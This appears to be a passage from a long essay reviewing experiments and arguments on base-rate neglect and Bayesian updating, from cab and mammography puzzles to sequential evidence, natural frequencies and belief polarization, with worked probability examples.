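In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and at the University of East Anglia about a genetic trait found in a very small proportion of newborns. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% have it. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have the trait? If "very small" means 1%, the answer is 98.3%. A positive result on test B raises the probability from 1% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 25, even though 20% sounds like weak evidence, or even evidence against the trait.

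Of the 93 students who answered this version, 3% answered 91% or more, which is correct for any proportion up to 5%. Many used one of a few simple rules. The last column shows the answer each rule would produce for the two reports that each raise a claim's probability from 1% to 10%.

| Rule | Answer for the two tests | Share of students | Answer for the two 10% reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two figures | 14% | 14% | 1% |
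| Take the average | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Take the larger | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| Treat them as two separate chances of having the trait | 76% | 4% | 19% |
| Bayes' rule | 91% or more | 3% | 55% |

Only a fifth of the students gave an answer above 70%, so most did not see that a second positive test should raise the probability above that given by the stronger test alone. Results were no better when Piccione and Rubinstein changed the figures to 80% and 60%, or changed the subject from babies to undergraduates who might go on to graduate school. In another version, 92 students judged two pairs of tests at once. About 60% applied the same simple rule to both pairs, and nobody answered correctly.

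Piccione and Rubinstein did not pay for correct answers and made no claim about how common each rule is among the public. The mistake still seems robust, because colleagues familiar with probability theory were also surprised by the answer.

Base-rate neglect usually makes people believe improbable things too readily, but here it makes them too skeptical. Someone who dropped the prior from the formula would multiply odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 1 to 4 and get 37%. People who average also end up too low. They stay at 10% however many independent reports of 10% they hear, while three such reports should take a Bayesian to 93%.

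In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, two jurors think a defendant is 10% likely to be guilty, and each then receives a clue that is wrong one time in ten. Either clue alone makes guilt 50% likely, and both together make it 90% likely, but a juror who averages the two estimates stays at 50% and will not convict.

Averaging is easier to defend outside the survey, because the question told students that the tests were independent, and witnesses often are not. If a second report merely repeats the first, the larger figure is correct.

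### One report after another

The students saw both test results at once. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) studied evidence that arrives in sequence by having 240 people on Prolific guess which of two decks a computer had chosen. They drew four cards, one at a time, and gave a probability after each. Each deck's main colour made up 60% of its cards in some groups and 80% in others. Sarnoff set aside participants who made basic errors in half or more of their answers.

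A Bayesian ignores the order of the cards. Most participants also ignored it, but a quarter to a third reacted strongly when the last card contradicted the earlier ones. This minority's final belief in the right deck was 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the contradictory card came earlier. Many of them came to favour the wrong deck after, for example, three blue cards and then an orange one, but their answers recovered as soon as another blue card appeared. The stronger influence of recent beads that Ashinoff and colleagues measured could likewise come from a minority who overreact to surprises, rather than from a mild tendency in everyone.

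Sarnoff's second finding applied to nearly everyone. She later gave the same people a numerical starting probability, showed them a single card and asked for an update. She asked about enough starting points to match most steps in a sequence to a one-off question with the same probability and card. Bayes' rule gives the same answer to both. But when the last of four cards agreed with the majority, the beliefs people had built up themselves ended more extreme than the matching one-off answers, by 7 points with the 60% decks and 14 points with the 80% decks.

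People seem to have judged the sequence as a whole, perhaps by counting colours, instead of updating their last answer card by card. With the 60% decks, this worked well on average. After three cards favouring one deck and one favouring the other, the average answer was 68.7%, and Bayes' rule gives 69%. So earlier evidence did not fade as quickly as the theory of Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin implies. However, the screen kept every card in view, whereas people have to remember the ghost stories they heard over the past ten years.

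Two people may start from the same probability, one because she has gathered such stories herself and the other because a friend told him the figure. If the finding carries over to these stories, she will be surer than he is, even after both hear the same new story.

### Judgments at priors below 1%

None of these experiments used a prior close to that of an extraordinary claim. The lowest prior that Augenblick and colleagues used was 25%. Sarnoff's priors went up to 95% for one deck, which left 5% for the other. Piccione and Rubinstein's surveys mentioned only "a very small proportion". The clearest evidence for priors of 1% or less comes from questions about a single case, such as the cab problem with 1% Green cabs and the Harvard question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000.

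The Harvard answers suggest that average weights become misleading when the prior is this low. Benjamin's averages for people who saw a single signal and were paid for accuracy, a *c* of 0.86 and a *d* of 0.43, imply an answer of about 40%, but 38 of the 60 doctors and students said either 2% or 95%. When the prior is low, people who use it give very different answers from people who don't, and an average falls between the two.

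People may also change their beliefs by a fixed amount, whatever their prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports that, in an experiment on whether a selected project would succeed, beliefs moved by about the same number of percentage points regardless of the share of successful projects. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move someone from 50% to 80%, a change of 30 points, but from 1% to only 3.9%. Someone who always moved 30 points would go from 1% to 31%, and from one in a million to about 30%. In the last case, the error in her odds would be at least a thousand times larger than the error ordinary neglect of a cab company's market share could cause.

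The card experiments instead suggest that people would underestimate the probability of an extraordinary claim with strong evidence. The estimates from the version with several decks, which allow for slight base-rate neglect, are 0.87 for *k*, 0.69 for β and 0.94 for *d*. For a claim with prior odds of one in a million and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, they give a probability of about 1 in 16,000, while the correct answer is about 1 in 1,000. Benjamin's weights for paid participants give 50%. Both sets of estimates describe ordinary probabilities reasonably well, but their results for this claim differ by a factor of thousands.

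The matter would be hard to settle with experiments like these, even with lower priors. Sarnoff's participants could enter only whole percentages, so nobody could have answered 0.1%. Paying participants for accuracy hardly helps. Under a common scheme, the chance of a bonus falls with the square of the error, so a person who says 1% when the answer is 0.1% loses, on average, less than half a cent of a $50 prize.

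Another difficulty is that experimenters tell people what prior to start from. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that someone told to start from 80% may not behave like someone who has come to believe 80% through experience. Their basketball fans, who mostly updated from their own previous answers, gave those answers almost full weight. A person who has lived for 40 years without seeing a ghost also has a prior learned from experience. So did Griffiths's students when they read about psychics and coins, but his estimates assume that people give their priors full weight, so they cannot test whether people do.

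## When people use base rates and when they ignore them

Estimates of the weight people give to a prior range from about 0.12, for the volunteers who read about engineers and lawyers, to more than 0.94, for those who guessed between Augenblick's decks of cards. Differences between the volunteers seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so the tasks must matter. Researchers have changed one feature of a problem at a time, such as the form of the numbers, their order or the story around them, to find out when people use a base rate.

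### Counts instead of percentages

The medical test problem is much easier when it is stated in numbers of people instead of percentages. Given 120 true positives and 170 false positives among 1,000 people, finding the chance that someone who tests positive is sick takes one addition and one division. Someone who has only the percentages must multiply 15% by 80%, multiply 85% by 20%, add the results and divide. Psychologists call the counts of people natural frequencies. They all come from one group and keep its proportions, so they already include the base rate. There are only 120 true positives because only 150 of the 1,000 people were sick.

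Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue that human minds evolved to learn from counts, long before anyone used percentages. They imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, ten of them with a certain disease. Eight of the ten had a symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out that the chance of disease is 8 in 103, or about 8%. She doesn't need to know how common the disease is. On this view, people may fail the classic base-rate puzzles because the numbers come in the wrong form, much as a pocket calculator fails with Roman numerals.

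They tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved 15 problems, including the cab and mammography problems, in two versions a week apart. The students wrote out their working, and a solution counted as Bayesian only if both the answer and the working were right. Some versions gave the base rate and the test's two accuracy figures. Others gave only the two numbers needed for the answer. In the medical example, these are how many people are sick and test positive, and how many test positive in total. The table shows the share of Bayesian solutions.

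| Numbers in the problem | As percentages | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate and both accuracy figures | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two numbers required | 28% | 50% |

In about 21% of all answers, the students gave the share of people who were both sick and positive, or a figure close to it. In the medical example that would be 12%, which is far too low because it hasn't been divided by the share of people who test positive. The students ignored the base rate less often. In only about 9% of answers, they made the typical error in the cab problem and gave the rate at which the test detects the disease, or something near it.

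Describing groups instead of individuals does not by itself help people use base rates. In a second study, 15 students at the University of Konstanz solved 24 problems in three versions each. Half the problems gave the probability that one woman with cancer will test positive, and half gave the percentage of women with cancer who test positive. The students produced 66 Bayesian solutions to the single-person problems and 60 to the percentage problems. Percentages of groups, or relative frequencies, require the same multiplications as probabilities, because each percentage refers to a different group.

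Later experiments found the same advantage for counts but much lower success. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research, put correct answers at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Weber and colleagues found that many people who fail with natural frequencies turn the counts back into percentages before they calculate. Doctors do better. In a reply to critics, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers to four diagnostic problems were Bayesian when the problems used counts.

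In 2007, the psychologists Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman proposed a rival explanation: counts help because they show how one group sits inside another, so people can see that those who are sick and test positive are part of everyone who tests positive. On this view, people need not have evolved to handle counts in particular, and any presentation that makes the nested groups clear should help, including a diagram or well-chosen percentages. The Salzburg results partly support this. Percentages that directly described the nested groups raised success from 16% to 28%, but counts raised it to about 50%, so counts seem to have some further advantage, even if it is only easier arithmetic.

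The two explanations also differ on who should benefit from counts. If minds handle counts automatically, careful thinkers should have little advantage, but they should do better if counts help by showing how sets fit together, because working with sets takes deliberate effort. *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* (Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer) found that people's cognitive abilities and thinking styles predicted their success with counts as well as with probabilities. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found, among 342 college students, that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Both results fit the nested-sets explanation better. However, *Measures of Bayesian Reasoning Performance on "Normal" and "Natural" Frequency Tasks* (2016) found no link between the format and avoiding errors such as base-rate neglect, so it did not support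 the idea that counts prompt people to think more deliberately.

### A cause for the false alarms

The mammography problem gives a false positive rate without explaining why healthy women test positive. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, argues that this omission leads to mistakes because people judge probabilities with a mental model of what causes what. Cancer causes positive mammograms, so people can fit into that model how common cancer is and how often it produces a positive result. Because the false positives have no stated cause, people misuse their rate or ignore it.

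Krynski and his supervisor, Joshua Tenenbaum, therefore gave the false positives a cause. In one such wording, 30% of the women have a harmless cyst and half of the women with cysts get a positive mammogram, which replaces the statement that 15% of women without cancer test positive. If 1% of women have cancer and the test detects 80% of cases, 1,000 women will include 8 positives from cancer and about 150 from cysts, so a woman with a positive result has about a 5% chance of cancer. The arithmetic hardly changes, but both kinds of positive result now have an explanation. In their 2007 paper, they showed that clarifying the causes this way significantly improved people's answers.

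McNair and Feeney (2015) repeated the comparison in *Whose statistical reasoning is facilitated by a causal structure intervention?* and found that the causal version helped only participants who were good with numbers. It produced no overall gain in their second experiment. In Chapman and Liu's study, counts also helped only the more numerate participants. Both changes seem to help people see which numbers belong together, but don't give them the skill to combine them.

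Bar-Hillel's story of the two motors improved people's answers by making the base rate causal, but other attempts to do this have failed, including one by Bruno Kopp.

### Urns and taxis

*Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) analyses answers that Kopp collected in 1988 from 48 people at the University of Konstanz, nearly all of them students. Each person solved 12 problems with the same mathematical structure. Some were about an urn picked at random, with a drawn ball as evidence of the urn's colour. Others were about a cab in an accident, with a witness's report as the evidence. In another version of the cab problem, the base rate was each company's share of drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents, which is better evidence of who causes them than its share of cabs. Each problem gave either one ball or witness, or three that agreed. The base rates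 averaged 15%, and each ball or witness was right about 78% of the time.

| Average answer | One ball or witness | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Urn | 38% | 36% |
| Cab, ordinary base rate | 60% | 72% |
| Cab, causal base rate | 65% | 71% |
| Bayes' rule | 38% | 88% |

With one witness, people gave the base rate too little weight, and the causal version did not help. With urns, they made the opposite error and hardly reacted to the evidence. Their average estimate was the same after three balls of the same colour as after one, although it should have risen to 88%.

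The 38% for a single ball matches Bayes' rule exactly, but mostly because errors on either side cancelled out. About 35% of the answers were within three points of the base rate, 29% were that close to the correct answer, and 25% were that close to the ball's reliability. In the cab problem, 60% of people gave the witness's reliability and only 2% gave the correct answer.

When Kopp restated the ordinary cab problem in relative frequencies, describing what happens over many accidents, the average answer for one witness rose from 60% to 77%, further from the correct 38%. Relative frequencies had not helped in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second study either.

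Kopp explains the contrast as competition for attention. Urns and balls make people think about chance, and so about the base rate, whereas a story with a witness draws attention to the witness. In his model, the prior weight *d* and the evidence weight *c* always add up to 1, so more weight on one means less on the other. The general idea is plausible, but a fixed sum of 1 is not, because Benjamin's averages add up to 0.80 when people see a whole sample at once and 1.41 when signals arrive one at a time. Kopp's participants also fell well short of 88% with three witnesses. Anyone who ignored the base rate but read the evidence correctly would have said about 98%, so the participants were underweighting the evidence as well as the base rate.

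### The same facts in a different order

A prior and a piece of evidence can carry the same information. If 85% of projects fail, someone who knows this starts from an 85% probability of failure. Someone who starts from even odds and then sees a test that is right 85% of the time predict failure also arrives at 85%. Agranov and Reshidi (2024) used this equivalence in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating* to test whether people neglect base rates because they are base rates.

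About 100 Prolific participants in each condition judged the chance that a project would succeed. In one condition, they learned that 85% of projects fail and that a test with 80% accuracy had predicted success, the same numbers as in the cab problem. Their average answer was 64%, while the correct answer was 41%. In another condition, they learned that half of all projects succeed and saw two test results together. A test with 85% accuracy predicted failure, and one with 80% accuracy predicted success. The correct answer was again 41%, and the average answer was 42%. Answers were that accurate on average from the first of 20 rounds.

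The name "prior" did not matter. When participants saw the stronger test's result first and then the weaker test's, they averaged 61%, which is not statistically different from the 64%. When they saw the weaker test's result first, they averaged 32%. In both cases they gave too much weight to the result they saw last, although the earlier one was still on the screen. Agranov and Reshidi then repeated the experiment with tests of 95% and 85% accuracy.

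| How the two tests appeared | Average with 85% against 80% | Average with 95% against 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 42% | 33% |
| Stronger test first | 61% | 64% |
| Weaker test first | 32% | 25% |
| Bayes' rule | 41% | 23% |

With the harder numbers, showing the tests together still helped but no longer led to the right answer. People can handle extreme probabilities when they have nothing to combine. After a single test with 95% accuracy predicted failure, nearly 80% of participants correctly put the chance of success at 5%. Their trouble was in seeing how much more a 95% test is worth than an 85% one. They partly judged by the plain difference between the two, as if

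chance of success = 50% − accuracy of the test against + accuracy of the test in favour

This rule gives 45% for the easier pair, close to the correct 41%, so the accurate average answer there does not prove that anyone used Bayes' rule. It gives 40% for the harder pair, where the correct answer is 23%. Across all their pairs of tests, Agranov and Reshidi estimate that people's answers fell about 42% of the way from this rule's answers to those given by Bayes' rule.

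For an extraordinary claim, the rule would be badly wrong. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to a negative result from a test that is 99.99% accurate. If a report that is 99% accurate then supports the claim, the two accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, so the rule gives the claim a 49% probability, whereas Bayes' rule gives about 1%. Someone 42% of the way from the first answer to the second would say 29%. Agranov and Reshidi tested nothing so extreme, but 99% and 99.99% do look like much the same degree of certainty to anyone who thinks in percentages.

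### Two hundred rounds of feedback

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether base-rate neglect fades with practice, using 128 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The task again used the cab problem's numbers. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test is right 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, students stated the chance of success after a positive and after a negative result, then learned what the test had shown and whether the project had succeeded. Every past result stayed on the screen.

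Half of the students were told the base rate (15%) and the test's accuracy (80%), while the other half had no figures and could learn only from the results. In the first round, 56% of the informed students answered as if the base rate didn't matter, giving 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answers. After 200 rounds, the informed students' average answer for a positive test had fallen only from 64% to 54%. The students without figures ended at 46%, closer to the correct 41%, so knowing the relevant facts had made the informed students worse at the task. The difference came entirely from those who had ignored the base rate at the start. The other informed students learned as much as the uninformed ones.

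Esponda and colleagues suspected that the students who said 80% were too sure of their answer to learn, so they ran the experiment again with one change. After the first round, the computer told students that their answers were wrong, without saying why or by how much. Their average answer after 200 rounds fell to 43%, which shows that students were able to learn.

In another version, students could stop at any point and have their latest answers applied to the remaining rounds, though stopping would not let them leave earlier. About half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, and only 4% chose to see all 200. Of those without the figures, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200.

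A simple model separates the students' confidence from their attention:

belief = (confidence × starting belief + attention × cases seen × observed rate) / (confidence + attention × cases seen)

Confidence here is how many real cases a student's starting belief is worth to her, and attention is the share of the feedback she takes in. Esponda and colleagues estimate confidence at 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for the others, and attention at 0.10 and 0.18. Over 200 rounds a student sees about 59 positive tests. An informed student takes in the equivalent of 6 of them, so her starting belief, worth 4.2 cases, still makes up about 42% of her final answer. For the others, the starting belief makes up about 17%. Attention was low in both groups, but it rose when the experimenters showed a running table with the share of successes among positive tests. With the table, the informed students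 ended at 44% and the others at 41%.

The informed students applied some of what they had learned to a new problem. At the end, everyone received the figures for a problem in which 95% of projects succeed and the test is 85% accurate. About a quarter of the originally informed students ignored the new base rate, compared with nearly half of the others. But even the informed students put the chance of success after a negative test at 41% on average, when the correct answer was 77%.

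Esponda and colleagues conclude that mistakes last when people are confident in them. They found further support in a voting game in which one option seemed risky but wasn't. When they described the options plainly, 57% of players were making the best choice by the end. A more convoluted description made players less confident, and 70% were making the best choice by the end.

### What people already believe

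All these experiments gave people the base rate or results from which to learn it. In *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference* (2002), Jonathan Evans and colleagues compared base rates that people already believed with figures stated in the problem. Their results suggest that the base rates people already believe have more influence. Griffiths's students fit this finding well, because they demanded far more evidence from a psychic than from a drug although nobody had given them a base rate for either. The predictions about Tom W. do not fit, because those students ignored what they already knew about the size of each field. The two cases may differ because hearing of a psychic immediately makes people wonder whether such a thing can happen, while nothing in the sketch of Tom W. prompts them to think about how many students each field has.

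Suppose someone hears from a neighbour that a healer cured her bad back by touch. Unlike a doctor who sees every patient, the listener usually hears only about the recoveries. If 1,000 people with bad backs visit the healer, and 200 of them would have recovered within a month anyway, then even if the touch does nothing, 200 people have a sincere story to tell. The other 800 have little reason to bring the subject up. A listener who has heard five such stories has counted five recoveries and no failures. People handle counts well, but these are not natural frequencies because they leave out the failures.

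The story also offers only one cause for the recovery. A friend who mentions that most bad backs get better by themselves gives the listener another explanation, as the harmless cyst did for the positive mammogram. This is probably more useful than telling her that the claim is improbable. As in the taxi problem, she hears from a witness and sees no element of chance. She also hears the report after a lifetime in which nobody was healed by touch, and Agranov and Reshidi's participants gave too much weight to the information they received last.

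Feedback is unlikely to correct the listener. The students in Santa Barbara learned the truth after every round, and many still kept their first answer. The neighbour's back recovers in the same way whether or not the healer helped. The listener also has no computer to tell her she is wrong, only other people whose word she has to weigh as well.

Her own opinion of healers might lead her to use a prior here, but that protects her only if she is sceptical of them. A listener who already believes in healing, as many Americans do, could give her prior its full weight and still believe the neighbour.

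## Faulty updating or different priors

Someone who already believes in healers can hear that a neighbour's back recovered after a healer touched it and become 90% sure that touch cures bad backs, without breaking Bayes' rule. An observer who knows only that she is 90% sure cannot tell whether she updated badly or started from a high prior. In the classic puzzles, the experimenter supplies the prior and works out the right answer from it. Critics have argued for more than forty years that this does not settle whether participants updated badly, because they may have good reason to reject that prior or the experimenter's reading of the evidence.

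Kahneman and Tversky compared errors of judgment to optical illusions, which fool people even after they learn about them. In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West defended the textbook answers to reasoning puzzles by noting that, on many of them, people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability give the textbook answer more often. They argued that this would be unlikely if the textbook answers were wrong. Base rates fit this argument less well. In experiments with more than 900 people that they published in 1998, those who treated a test's false positive rate as relevant had higher ability scores, but those who treated the base rate as relevant did not.

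### Cohen's patient and Koehler's courtroom

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the most sweeping objection in a 1981 article, arguing that experiments could not demonstrate human irrationality. In his view, rules of reasoning get their authority only from the considered intuitions of ordinary people, so people may make mistakes or lack training, but their basic competence cannot be at fault.

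Cohen illustrated this with a patient who has one of two diseases with the same symptoms. Disease A is 19 times as common as disease B. Both are fatal without treatment, and she cannot safely take both treatments. A test that is right 80% of the time for either disease indicates B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has A is still 19/23, or 83%. He held that she would be irrational to take the treatment for A, because she wants to know about her own illness, not how common each disease is among other people.

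Counting patients shows why this is wrong. Of 2,000 people in her position, 1,900 have A and 100 have B. The test indicates B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. Treating all 460 for B would save 80 of them, while treating them all for A would save 380. Nothing she knows distinguishes her from the rest of the 460. If, for example, she had just come back from a region where B is common, she would have a reason to start from a different prior, but she would still need one.

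Gigerenzer argued that Bayes' rule applies to the engineer-lawyer problem only if the descriptions were drawn at random, and that participants had little reason to believe they were. In his 1988 experiment with Hell and Blank, people who drew the descriptions from an urn used the proportions more than people who only read about the draw. He also pointed out that many statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. On that definition, the probability that a single cab is Green is undefined, so no answer about it can be wrong. Stating the puzzles as counts of cases avoids this problem and makes them easier, though most people still fail them.

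The argument about definitions seems weaker than the one about random drawing. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people readily judge the probability of single events, and we need such judgments to decide what to do. Someone who bets that each cab is Green, at odds that assume an 80% chance, will lose money over many such accidents, because on the textbook assumptions only 41 of every 100 cabs the witness calls Green would be Green.

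Koehler doubted those assumptions. He argued that base rates outside the laboratory are often out of date or come from the wrong group. A court might know how many cabs each company owns without knowing how often each company's drivers hit pedestrians and flee.

Koehler's point justifies some movement away from a prior of 15%, but not the most common answer, 80%. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so 80% is correct only for someone with a prior of exactly 50%, who treats the companies' sizes as irrelevant to which cab was involved. If people had merely doubted the base rate, their answers should have spread out between 41% and 80%, but more than a third of participants in Bar-Hillel's study answered 80%.

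### Birnbaum's witness

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum accepted Bayes' rule but questioned the likelihood ratio. In a 1983 article, he analysed the witness with signal detection theory, a model of how people decide from uncertain impressions. At night, each cab looks to the witness somewhere between clearly blue and clearly green. Green cabs look greener on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the witness must choose how green a cab has to look before he says "Green". His eyesight determines the overlap, but he can move this cut-off.

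A witness who names each colour correctly 80% of the time has set his cut-off for saying "Green" halfway between the two colours. That is sensible if the court tests him with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but it is a poor choice in a city where 85% of cabs are Blue. There he would misname 200 of every 1,000 cabs, while a witness who always said "Blue" would misname only 150. A witness who knows the proportion of Blue cabs and wants to make as few mistakes as possible will say "Green" only when a cab looks very green.

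The size of the effect depends on how the witness's impressions are distributed. If they follow a bell curve for each colour, with the same spread, the two averages must be 1.68 standard deviations apart for the witness to score 80% on both colours. The cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is where an impression is 85/15, or 5.7, times as probable from a Green cab as from a Blue one.

| | Halfway cut-off | Cut-off suited to the city |
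|---|---|---|
| Says "Green" when the cab is Green | 80% | 43% |
| Says "Green" when the cab is Blue | 20% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of "Green" | 4 | 14 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 cabs | 200 | 112 |
| Probability that the cab was Green | 41% | 71% |

If the witness allowed for the city's mix of cabs, the answer rises from 41% to 71%, even though the witness's eyesight, the city and the updating rule are the same. Someone who assumes the witness did so should therefore give an answer much closer to 80% than to 41%.

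This is a good argument about the puzzle, but it is less convincing as a defence of the people who answered it. As far as anyone knows, they never mentioned cut-offs, and people gave the same kind of answer where the argument does not apply. When Bar-Hillel described a witness who was right only half the time, the typical answer was 50%. On this account, a witness who cannot tell the colours apart and wants to make few mistakes would always say "Blue", so he would never report a Green cab. A laboratory test's cut-off stays the same however rare the disease is, yet 27 of the 60 people at Harvard said 95%.

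Birnbaum's analysis matters more for real witnesses than for the puzzle. A person who thinks that ghosts hardly ever appear, and reports one only when no other explanation seems possible, provides better evidence than her eyesight would suggest. Someone who expects to see ghosts provides weaker evidence. If the witness in the cab problem wrongly believed that 85% of the city's cabs were Green, the best cut-off given that belief would give his report of a Green cab a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, and the probability that the cab was Green would rise from 15% to 23%.

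### Almost any belief can count as Bayesian

Each of these defences changes the prior or the likelihood ratio until people's answers look reasonable. If a defender may change both without limit, no answer can count as a mistake. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) proved that any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule unless something restricts what participants may suppose about how an experiment works. This includes behaviour that looks like overconfidence or a refusal to change one's mind.

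For a yes-or-no claim, the only requirement is that the prior lies strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors the evidence can produce. Someone who starts at 50% meets this requirement if she would end at 49% after one message and 99% after another, but not if she would end at 51% or 99%, because she would then become surer whatever she heard.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, showed that even this requirement depends on the extra assumption that people expect only the messages that can really arrive. Without that assumption, and with a finite number of possibilities, the only constraint is that people cannot come to believe something they had given a probability of exactly zero.

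His proof works by adding a message that never comes. Suppose that everyone in a group starts by giving ghosts a probability of 1 in 10,000, hears a ghost story and ends at 90%. Nobody's belief ever falls, which looks impossible for Bayesians. But imagine that each of them had expected to hear such a story with a probability of only 1 in 18,000, and had planned to lower her belief to 1 in 20,000 if she heard nothing. Her prior is then the exact average of the two posteriors she expected:

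(1/18,000) × 90% + (17,999/18,000) × (1/20,000) = 1/10,000

Her update to 90% follows Bayes' rule, but it commits her to thinking that she would hear a ghost story half the time if ghosts existed and only once in 180,000 times if they didn't. People tell too many ghost stories for the second figure to be plausible. Following the rule therefore doesn't show that she reasoned well. Her mistake was in what she believed about the evidence rather than in the rule she used, and anyone who wants to call her update faulty has to show that she didn't hold those beliefs.

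This is why researchers need to know what people assume. Noor and Yang, for example, accept such a defense only if it comes with a plausible story, such as distrust of the source. Shmaya and Yariv note that Bayes' rule becomes testable again when the experiment limits what participants can suppose, for instance by producing the evidence in front of them. Gigerenzer did this with an urn in the engineers-and-lawyers problem.

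### How to test the updating

The most direct remedy is to ask people for their priors before they see any evidence, then give them evidence whose strength they know. Hill (2017) did this for political facts in *Learning Together Slowly*. People said how probable they thought a statement was, then received a signal that was true with a stated probability. Their beliefs moved about 73% as far as Bayes' rule required. They learned about as well as a perfect Bayesian when the signal agreed with what they already thought, so most of the shortfall presumably came from signals that contradicted them. This method doesn't measure how firmly people hold their priors, so Howe and colleagues asked for whole distributions.

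Assigning the evidence at random also helps. The groups then start with the same mix of priors, so any difference between them afterwards comes from the evidence. But random assignment does not show how strong the participants thought the evidence was, so it cannot show on its own that they updated too much or too little.

Real evidence rarely has a known strength, and Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a test that does without it. A Bayesian changes her mind because she is learning, so over time she should become more certain about as fast as her beliefs move. For a belief with probability *p*, they define

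uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

movement = sum of (each change in *p*)²

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when the person is sure. The theorem is that, on average, the movement in a Bayesian's beliefs equals the fall in her uncertainty. An example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
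|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

A single person fails the test only if her beliefs swing a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts from even odds has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take about 17 swings between 30% and 70%. The test is far more powerful with many people or many questions. They applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had updated their predictions of nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so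 on others. In simple settings, base-rate neglect causes excess movement, because someone who underweights her earlier beliefs changes her mind too much and ends up too unsure. Overreaction to each piece of news does too, so the test alone does not identify the cause.

The theorem strictly limits how much a Bayesian's belief in an extraordinary claim should move. Someone who gives ghosts a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an uncertainty of about 0.0001, so her belief should hardly ever move much. The chance that it will ever reach 10% is at most 1 in 1,000, because otherwise her later beliefs would not average out to her prior. If one in 20 people who claimed such a prior wavered that far after an evening of stories, either their updating or their stated priors would be wrong. Nobody seems to have collected data on this, and polls that offer answers such as "probably" and "definitely" are too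 coarse to provide it.

Someone can fail the test without misapplying Bayes' rule, because the theorem behind the test assumes that evidence turns up about as often as the person expects. The woman who thought that ghost stories were nearly unheard of would fail badly, even though her arithmetic was perfect. The test can therefore show that something more than an unusual prior about ghosts is at fault, but not whether the fault lies in her updating or in her beliefs about evidence.

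### When the same evidence should drive people apart

Political and scientific disputes often seem to show faulty updating. Two people with opposite views read the same report, and each becomes more confident in their original view. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have cited it as proof of irrationality. If two people agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction.

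Two people need not agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, even if they agree about nearly everything else. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, to work out when two reasonable people with opposing beliefs should both strengthen them (polarization), when both should weaken them, and when one should strengthen and the other weaken. Polarization cannot happen when only the disputed claim affects the evidence. It can happen when the evidence also depends on something else about which the two people hold different beliefs.

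Suppose two listeners hear a panel of scientists declare that telepathy does not exist. They agree that an honest panel would say this 90% of the time if telepathy were unreal and 10% of the time if it were real. They also agree that a panel bent on hiding the truth would say it 50% of the time if telepathy were unreal and 90% of the time if it were real. They disagree about which kind of panel this is.

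| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the panel is honest | 90% | 10% |
| Belief in telepathy before | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of the panel's statement | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Belief in telepathy after | 5% | 86% |

Both listeners have followed Bayes' rule exactly. The believer's opinion of scientists turns a denial into mild support for telepathy. An experimenter who asked only about telepathy would conclude that at least one of the listeners was irrational. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp simulated many models with Bayesian listeners and found that polarization was fairly common among them.

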